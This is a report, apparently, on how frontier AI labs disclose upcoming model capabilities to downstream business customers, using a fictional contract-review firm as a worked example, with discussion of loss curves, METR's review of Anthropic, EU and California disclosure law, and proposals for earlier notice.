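METR studied Anthropic's internal research data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, mentions internal suites of research tasks, a staff survey on model use, and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

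A lab learns about a coming model in stages. Its training plan shows roughly when the model could be ready and how much computing power will go into it. During pretraining, the first training stage, the lab can track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Benchmark scores are more informative after reinforcement learning, and staff then use the model and learn whether it is good at real work.

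A lab's staff may be able to use stronger models months before its customers can. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes charts that Anthropic published on 4 December. The charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, which had gone on sale that same month.

If Anthropic had described the August model when it was new and released it in December, Redmere would have had nearly four months' warning. That is enough time to test a replacement model but less than half the time Redmere needs to retrain its reviewers. Labs may also change a model before selling it or never sell it at all, so an internal score may not reflect what customers will be able to buy.

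### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, a model reads a great deal of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a test text gives

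loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84. Raising *e* to the power of −0.84 gives 43%, the model's typical probability for the right token. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

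On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki writes that the decision to publish took some thought because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

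Loss falls smoothly as labs add computing power, so they can predict the loss of a large training run from small ones. Suppose a lab trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and gets losses of 1.40, 1.24 and 1.11. The first step cut the loss by 0.16 and the second by 0.13, or about 0.8 times as much. If the pattern holds, the next two steps would cut it by about 0.10 and 0.08, so a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest test run should reach about 0.93. The lab can make this estimate before it pays for the large run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 paper that made these scaling laws widely known.

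*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Any downstream firm would have been interested in this change, but OpenAI published the data nine months after it happened, which is as long as Redmere needs to retrain its reviewers.

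Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If OpenAI's best model stood at 0.76 in November, it would reach that range in about five to six months at the new rate, around April or May 2027, or in about three to four years at the old rate. But the new rate is estimated from less than a year of models, and "transformative" is too vague to show how contracts would be affected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

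### What the curve leaves out

Labs measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code or act as an assistant, so gains from that second stage never appear on the loss curve. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The scores below come from a Chinese news report on the exchange, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), and the losses come from a blogger's summary of it, 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢* (2026).

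| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points, or about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year, while the loss hardly moved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored below both reasoning models.

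OpenAI's loss curve before 2026 was also a poor guide to capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's models went from answering exam questions to completing software tasks that take people hours. An outsider who had seen only the loss curve in 2024 would have forecast stagnation, much as the press did that November. The blog interprets OpenAI's loss as falling again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so pretraining and post-training both seem to have been improving in 2026.

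Losses are hard to compare between models. Newer OpenAI models use a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer makes tokens 10% longer on average, an equally good model gets a loss per token about 10% higher, because the same text contains fewer tokens. The blog repeats a concern that OpenAI's curve doesn't correct for this, which could hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that measurement could explain the curve's shape. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

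Kaplan adds that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains. That matters mainly if regulators or rival labs set limits based on loss, as Pachocki proposes. Redmere has a simpler problem, since it sells contract review and OpenAI measured its loss on code.

### How well do labs forecast their own models?

The best public evidence is OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on a test of short programming problems, but it could not predict every score this way. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a past decision was good given what the person knew, had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

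That success applied only to scaling up one training method. Labs have since changed their methods often, and there is no equally well-established public scaling law for reinforcement learning. Anthropic evidently still makes forecasts, since METR saw its predictions for a future model, but it has not published them, so outsiders can't check their accuracy.

Google DeepMind has described the pace of its progress without publishing a forecast. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

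Customers saw much less steady progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored the model at 53 on its own intelligence index, 23 points above Google's previous model of that tier. Google hadn't released a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, so some of that jump was months of progress released at once. The company's explanation also shifted quickly. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant gains made after October, but a customer reading both statements would not know which to plan on.

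Anthropic has measured its own pace several times. It estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two in August and at least 1.5 in September. Brinsa writes that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic judged its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. In the system card for a Haiku model, from its smaller tier, Anthropic estimated that the slope of its capability scores had risen by a factor of about 1.7. Both kinds of figure describe past progress, but they measure different things, because AI can double the output of research staff without doubling the rate at which models improve.

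An earlier Anthropic assessment had weaker evidence behind it. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

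Lab leaders do make dated predictions in public, and some have come due.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February 2025: GPT-4.5 within weeks and GPT-5 within months | GPT-4.5 came out that month and GPT-5 in August |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | In October 2025 Amodei said this was true inside Anthropic; across the software industry the share was far lower |
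| Altman, June 2025: 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights | AI produced original results in mathematics from early 2026, including a Millennium Prize solution in September |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, November 2026: fundamental pretraining advances could arrive in a burst as soon as 2027 | Not yet due |

Altman's first prediction was right, but "months" turned out to mean almost six, and a firm can't schedule a ten-week migration around that. His 2025 prediction about novel insights was better than most forecasters managed at the time. Amodei's prediction is the most useful to a downstream firm because it missed by describing what was about to happen inside a lab with the newest models and plenty of computing power, when most other companies were well behind. This fits Todd's rule of adding up to a year to such predictions. Four predictions are too few to score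 people who make many, and these are among the best known, so they may not be typical.

### What reaches a downstream firm, and when

Little of this reaches customers before a release. What does reach them gives very different amounts of notice.

| What the firm gets | Who gets it | Notice of a new model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement schedule | All customers | None; it says when the old model stops, with 60 days' warning from Anthropic and usually six months from OpenAI |
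| System card | Everyone | Usually none, because the lab publishes it with the model |
| Early access | Customers the lab selects | Weeks or months for them, none for the rest |
| Restricted release | Chosen organisations, though the public learns that the model exists | Nine weeks, in the case of Claude Mythos Preview |

A system card is the fullest description of a model that most customers see, but labs use it mainly to describe the model's dangers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and on cybersecurity. Redmere could learn from such a report whether a model might help someone make a weapon, but would still have to run its private test set to see how the model handles a liability cap.

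Early access helps the customers who get it. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Google was rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to selected users before releasing it to the public. Everyone else could read its score but couldn't test it on their own work. They also couldn't budget for it, because Google was charging half price and had not confirmed when the discount would end. The discount cut the cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index from $3.98 to $1.99, and a firm quoting annual prices in October would have had to assume the higher figure.

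Labs also give early access to outside evaluators. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November 2025 release and published a summary, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Such testers look for dangerous abilities and publish on the lab's timetable, so their work rarely gives a business any warning.

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was the most selective about who could use a model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to look for security flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, so that maintainers could fix them before attackers had similar tools.

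Finding flaws was quicker than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% had been fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger, but a nine-week head start also seems to have been short for fixing flaws.

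Partners in the programme could try the model on their own code from April. Other downstream firms, including Redmere, had only the published scores and the knowledge that a stronger model existed, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products, were partners. The security reason for the restriction is strong, and a legal software firm had no claim to a place. But the arrangement gave some of the largest companies in the industry early access to a model their smaller rivals would also come to depend on. Google has since set up its own trusted-access programme, Fairwind, for Gemini 4 Argon.

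### What the law requires

Of the two main jurisdictions, only the European Union has rules specifically for this supplier relationship. Article 53 of its AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires a lab to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let those firms understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as intended tasks, release date, architecture, the formats and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data. It does not list benchmark scores, planned successors or retirement dates.

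The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that labs can use to show they comply, turns this into a standard form. A signatory fills in the form when it puts a model on the market and sends a downstream firm the relevant parts within 14 days of a request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 53 still binds both companies.

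Redmere could therefore ask for documentation on any model it can already buy in the EU, but not on one due next spring. One provision of the Act, Article 52, does apply to models still in training. It requires a lab to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations of training compute, which the lab may well know before training ends. The lab has no duty to tell customers.

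California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they release it, so a lab can comply on release day without giving any advance notice. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. Under the one duty that covers unreleased models, these large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and cover risks of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, rather than commercial capabilities such as contract review.

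SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may also miss some important models. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, and that many used far fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards the total, so a model near the threshold could still cross it, but one well below it would not, though Anthropic publishes system cards either way. Caputo (2025) anticipated this problem when reasoning models were new, arguing in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, and that the shift to reasoning undermines this assumption.

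### What METR saw at Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a lab can tell the public about progress that the lab does not disclose and the law does not require it to disclose. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR studied records and talked to researchers but did not try the unreleased models itself. It dated those models by when most Anthropic employees first got access to them, which shows progress that outsiders who track product launches would miss.

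METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, quote METR's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two. They also quote its judgement that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, which METR could make only because it had read both versions of that report.

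Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's post, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

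Anthropic's reason is plausible, since knowing which research direction worked would help a rival skip the ones that didn't. It is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares that month. The public evidence isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

The published part of the assessment is useful to Redmere because it supports planning on a faster trend than the one from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic removed other parts, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to how long the faster trend will last. A month later, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve back to 2023. METR had seen pretraining data during its review, but it isn't clear whether that curve was among the evidence Anthropic withheld in November.

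## What further information from labs would help, and what would sharing it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves too late for Redmere to act on them, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's review. Either company could have told its customers more, or sooner. Whether a lab should share more depends partly on how much money the information would save its customers. The prepare-or-wait example gives a way to estimate that.

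### What notice is worth

Preparing for a model that can approve routine contracts on its own would take Redmere six months and cost $0.4 million, while being caught unprepared would cost it $2 million. Suppose Redmere puts the chance of such a model arriving within those six months at 30%, roughly what follows from giving the fast trend a 70% probability. Waiting would then cost $0.6 million on average, so Redmere prepares.

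Suppose a lab could tell Redmere for certain, six months ahead, whether the model was coming. Redmere would prepare only if it was, at an average cost of 0.3 × $0.4 million, or $0.12 million. The notice is therefore worth $0.28 million. All of that is money Redmere would otherwise have wasted in the 70% of cases when no such model arrives, so the saving doesn't come at a competitor's expense.

In the terms of the prepare-or-wait rule (chance *p*, cost *C*, loss *L*), perfect notice is worth

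min(C, p × L) − p × C

| Chance of the model arriving | Average cost without notice | Average cost with notice | Value of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.10m | $0.02m | $0.08m |
| 20% | $0.40m | $0.08m | $0.32m |
| 30% | $0.40m | $0.12m | $0.28m |
| 60% | $0.40m | $0.24m | $0.16m |
| 90% | $0.40m | $0.36m | $0.04m |

Advance notice from a lab is most useful when Redmere puts the chance of a capability jump at 20%, because preparing and waiting then look equally good. A firm that is already nearly sure whether a jump is coming learns little from the lab.

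Under this rule, less than six months' notice doesn't help, because Redmere has already had to choose. Real losses build up month by month, so a late start would still save some customers. Other decisions need less warning. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live product in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to changing a setting. A month's notice would have been too short for over a third of these companies, even though they only had to change the software.

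No lab can give perfect notice. Suppose a lab correctly predicts a pass for 80% of the models that would pass Redmere's test and wrongly predicts a pass for 20% of those that wouldn't. Redmere prepares when the lab says yes, which happens 38% of the time, and waits otherwise. Its average cost is $0.15 million for preparing plus $0.12 million for the models the lab missed, so the forecast is worth about $0.13 million, less than half as much as perfect notice. If the two rates were 60% and 40%, the forecast would be worth nothing, because the chance of a good enough model would still be 22% after the lab said no. That is above Redmere's 20% threshold, so Redmere would prepare whatever the lab said.

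### Proposals for governments and defenders

Most published proposals aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they would have labs inform governments first. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published one of the earlier plans after OpenAI declined to reveal how much computing power went into GPT-4. The plan, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that labs voluntarily send the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on their largest or most general models. The report would give the computing power used, the number and type of chips, the model's intended uses, and the results of every evaluation, including those for dangerous abilities. Labs would update it as work went on, ideally sending the first version at least a month before training and another at least a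 month before deployment.

A team of three would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials, so Redmere would learn nothing directly. Training and testing a large model takes months, so if officials had published a summary of the report from before training, it might have reached Redmere in time for its six-month project. A summary of the report sent a month before deployment would have been too late even for its ten-week migration.

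In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that labs tell the public more. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. Belfield lists eight things they could disclose before a training run begins. Redmere would care most about the expected training dates, computing power and capability level. Outsiders could also check these against one another. A lab that announced a long run on a huge cluster but predicted only a small gain would face questions.

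Belfield thinks that publishing the dates could help schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers prepare. Redmere is in a similar position because it has reviewers to retrain. But Belfield's capability levels describe how dangerous a model is, such as whether it is near a lab's threshold for helping to make weapons, so Redmere would still have to guess what a model at a given level could do with a contract.

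*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a channel for reporting specific dangerous abilities, modelled on how security researchers privately report software flaws. A lab, outside researcher or other finder reports the ability to a coordinator in the US government, who passes serious reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies but also companies that can act on them, and gives them as much time as possible before the public hears. Project Glasswing worked in a similar way in April 2026, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. Redmere would benefit when its software suppliers fixed flaws sooner, but it would learn nothing about its market. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Labs could then report too much, to avoid liability, or too little,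 if they weren't sure the law would protect them.

The proposal closest to Redmere's needs came in August 2026 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. IFP asks labs to publish how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell, how quickly their models are improving, and how well internal models do on long, messy tasks. Customers could then learn about a strong model before its release. IFP doesn't want a law requiring this, and would reserve legal requirements for information about managing risk. A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require labs to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but those reports would go to the Department of Commerce in confidence.

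*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, sorts information about the models labs use internally into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants labs to disclose new abilities soon after they notice them, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for labs to open all their research and objects that evaluators such as METR now have to justify in advance every item they want to publish.

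Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which governments confidentially collect figures, such as how labs divide their computing power between uses, and possibly combine them into industry totals. An industry total would suit Redmere well because it can buy from any lab. But there are so few frontier labs that if three report and a government publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the combined figure for the other two.

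### Options for ordinary customers

Nobody seems to have published a plan written for firms like Redmere, so the options below extend existing proposals or practices.

A lab could publish a release window, such as an 80% chance that its next large model will go on sale between April and June. Redmere could then schedule its tests and delay a price promise until the model is out. But the lab might not keep to the window, because labs also time releases to respond to competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

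A lab could also publish the score it expects on a public index, with a range. This would help Redmere judge whether to expect the fast trend, in which case it should spend $0.4 million to prepare, or the slow one, in which case it should wait and accept an expected loss of $0.25 million. If the fast trend has a 70% chance, knowing which is right saves $45,000 on average, bringing the average cost down to about $0.355 million. The saving is about a sixth of the value of perfect notice, because Redmere still doesn't know how good a model has to be to pass its own test.

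Results on particular kinds of work would reduce the remaining uncertainty. A lab could report how often its new model catches an uncapped liability clause and how many contracts it tried. But it would have to finish most of the training first, and it might choose the tasks on which the model looked best. Longer early access has the same timing problem. Redmere needs ten weeks to test a replacement, so access ten weeks before release would let it switch models on release day. Giving every customer this access would amount to releasing the model, unless the lab let them test it but not yet sell products built on it.

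If a lab gave a neutral testing body access to an unreleased model, the body could run Redmere's private test set on it and report only the pass rate to Redmere. The lab couldn't train on the questions because it would never see them, and the model's answers would stay hidden from Redmere. To check the 99.5% pass mark for Redmere's routine contracts, the body would need at least 600 test clauses.

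The nearest published idea is in Abaluck's (2026) *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency or contractor would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would run on secure computers with no outgoing connection and release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for regulators. Abaluck wants them to forecast disasters, such as an engineered epidemic, one to twelve months ahead, and would pause a lab's work if the probability rose too high. Because disasters are rare, Abaluck would first test the evaluators on more frequent events, including the release dates of major models and the benchmark scores of unreleased ones. Downstream firms would pay for forecasts of those dates and scores.

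| Information | Closest published proposal or practice | Likely notice | Use to Redmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release window | Belfield, for training dates | Six months or more | Timing tests and price promises |
| Expected score with a range | Belfield, for levels of risk | Six months or more | Choosing a trend, worth about $45,000 |
| Results by task | IFP, for messy tasks in general | A few months | Judging which work is at risk |
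| Longer early access | Labs' existing programmes for selected customers | However long the lab allows | Switching models on release day |
| Neutral tests on private sets | Abaluck, for insider forecasts | A few months | A direct answer about its own contracts |

The most useful information becomes available last. A lab can describe its training plan more than six months before a release, but nobody knows then how the model will handle contracts. The neutral body could give an almost certain answer, but only once the model existed, and a lab's internal model may be just three or four months ahead of its public one. That is enough time for the ten-week migration, but not for the $0.4 million project. Insider forecasts could help firms decide earlier if they proved accurate, but nobody has run Abaluck's test.

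### Would it help rival labs?

Labs have good reason to fear that competitors would use their disclosures. Belfield notes that published training dates could reveal a lab's costs and prompt rivals to change their release plans. Even an announcement with no technical detail can help rivals by showing them that they have fallen behind.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this with a lab that has found a dangerous ability in its own system and can prove it. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves. But a rival also reads the warning and knows that advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often, so it may speed up its own research. Reporting brings the lab a benefit *b* and costs *k* to verify and write up. If the rival speeds up with probability *x*, the lab expects to lose a further *K* × *x*. It reports when

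k < b − K × x

In Ding's numerical example, *b* is 4, and *k* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12. *K* is 3 for an advanced lab, which has a lead to lose, and 1 for any other lab. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced lab therefore reports a dangerous finding if *k* is below about 2.2, and any other lab does if *k* is below about 3.4, so 18% of advanced labs with such a finding report it, compared with 28% of the others.

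With Ding's numbers, the rival benefits from speeding up after a warning only if the chance that the warning came from an advanced lab is at least 60%. If the rival never sped up, that chance would be 70%, and it would benefit from speeding up. If it always sped up, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that the chance would fall to 44%, and it would no longer benefit. Speeding up after 61% of warnings keeps the chance at exactly 60%.

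Ding invented the numbers, and the model is about dangerous abilities rather than contract review, but the reasoning applies to any voluntary announcement that hints at a lead. The labs with the most surprising models have the strongest reason to say nothing, so Redmere shouldn't take silence as a sign that no jump is coming. Rewarding labs for reporting doesn't fix this. In the example, raising the benefit from 4 to 7 leads more labs to report, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the overall accident risk is higher than if labs couldn't issue warnings at all. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the warnings reduce accident risk by more than six times as much.

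Real labs react to hints. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

IFP argues that most or all frontier labs in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would barely change who leads. This argument is more convincing for scaling laws than for the score of a lab's next model, which its rivals want to know for the same reasons Redmere does.

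*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. In an illustrative version, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the limit, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added. That would give Redmere far more time, but it would require every lab to share its research, which is much more than an expected score. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

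Other work suggests that labs need to know something about one another before they can cooperate. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two competing firms can keep to a slowdown if they have some view of each other's progress and can treat each other as trustworthy and rational. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also calls on frontier labs to share safety research and ways to reduce racing, but it doesn't mention release dates or expected scores.

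### Would anyone believe it?

A lab gains from exaggerating how good its next model will be, since customers who expect a great one may delay switching to a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines a similar problem between two rival labs. Each lab has a private early warning system that measures how close AI is to causing serious harm. Each then decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

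In the paper's model, a lab that acts on a warning may lose its place in the race, so both labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even compelling evidence then fails to produce joint action, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Sharing evidence can make things worse if a lab picks out the most alarming results, because the other lab suspects exaggeration and trusts the warning less. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

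Redmere has no comparable model to test, so it is much less able than a rival lab to verify a lab's claims and has even more reason to discount a selective forecast. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such a public goal gives customers some idea of a lab's direction, but OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes results on faith in an institution. A neutral testing body would give Redmere the independent check it lacks.

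Customers could also check a lab's forecasts against the results. Suppose a lab publishes 20 expected scores over a couple of years, each with a range that it says has an 80% chance of containing the result. If the lab is well calibrated, about 16 results should fall within their ranges, and 12 or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. Customers would therefore soon have grounds to distrust a lab that kept missing, although in practice the evidence would build more slowly because forecasts for the same model tend to miss together. Customers have no such record today, and a lab that knew they were checking would have a reason not to exaggerate.

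Labs can also make honest mistakes. Belfield writes that training runs and scaling laws "are not an exact science", and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss well but not all of its test scores. Given this uncertainty, a lab can help more by sharing a range than by sharing nothing, provided the range is narrow enough to change what a customer does. A forecast can be better than chance and still have no value, as in the 60% and 40% example.

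Preparing disclosures also costs money, though Belfield thinks the cost would be a small fraction of that of a training run, since labs already hold the information. Mulani and Whittlestone worry that a lab which must report its evaluations may run fewer of them, and suggest promises about how officials could use the results. A LessWrong post, *Attaching requirements to model releases*, predicts that if requirements are tied to releases, companies will press safety staff to rush the work and do it badly. It suggests letting labs publish after a delay, which would make disclosure less of a burden but could remove the whole benefit for a firm that needs six months to prepare. A fixed quarterly date would avoid the rush at release while keeping the information more current.

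### Who should hear first?

Security is a strong reason to tell some audiences before others. Publishing a new hacking ability helps attackers as well as defenders, so O'Brien and colleagues' private channel makes sense for that information. Security doesn't justify secrecy about contract review. The testing body would need more careful security, because a thief who broke in might reach several labs' unreleased models. Labs could reduce that risk by keeping the models on their own computers and answering the body's questions remotely.

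Giving a few customers early access could also affect competition. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, labs may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Another law firm, Fenwick, warned businesses in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the criteria for becoming a partner are undefined and could affect competition.

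Customers still cannot see the White House framework for testing AI models, which the administration finished in August without publishing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was unclear which models the framework covered. In June, when OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, the company said this process shouldn't become the long-term default, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

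If a rival of Redmere's became a trusted partner ten weeks before release, it could launch on the first day while Redmere was still starting its tests. Telling only a few firms early can therefore leave the others worse off than if no firm had been told. Labs could avoid this by telling every customer at once, or by drawing lots for early access within an industry.

Stock market rules also favour telling everyone at once. Anthropic has been preparing to list its shares, and OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026). In the US, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") stops a listed company from giving market-moving information to investors or market professionals before it tells the public. The rule doesn't normally cover ordinary business conversations with customers, but some customers are also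 investors. Google and Amazon, for example, both own stakes in Anthropic and joined Project Glasswing. Customers could also trade other companies' shares based on what they learn. For example, anyone who had known about Anthropic's legal plugin in January could have bet against Thomson Reuters.

A public forecast solves that problem but exposes the lab to shareholder lawsuits if the forecast proves wrong. US law protects many forward-looking statements that carry suitable warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. A lab about to go public therefore has a legal reason to say little about its next model, just when new investors and customers would most like to know.

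| Audience | What it could receive | What Redmere would gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Training plans and full evaluation results, in confidence | Only what officials chose to publish | Leaks and paperwork |
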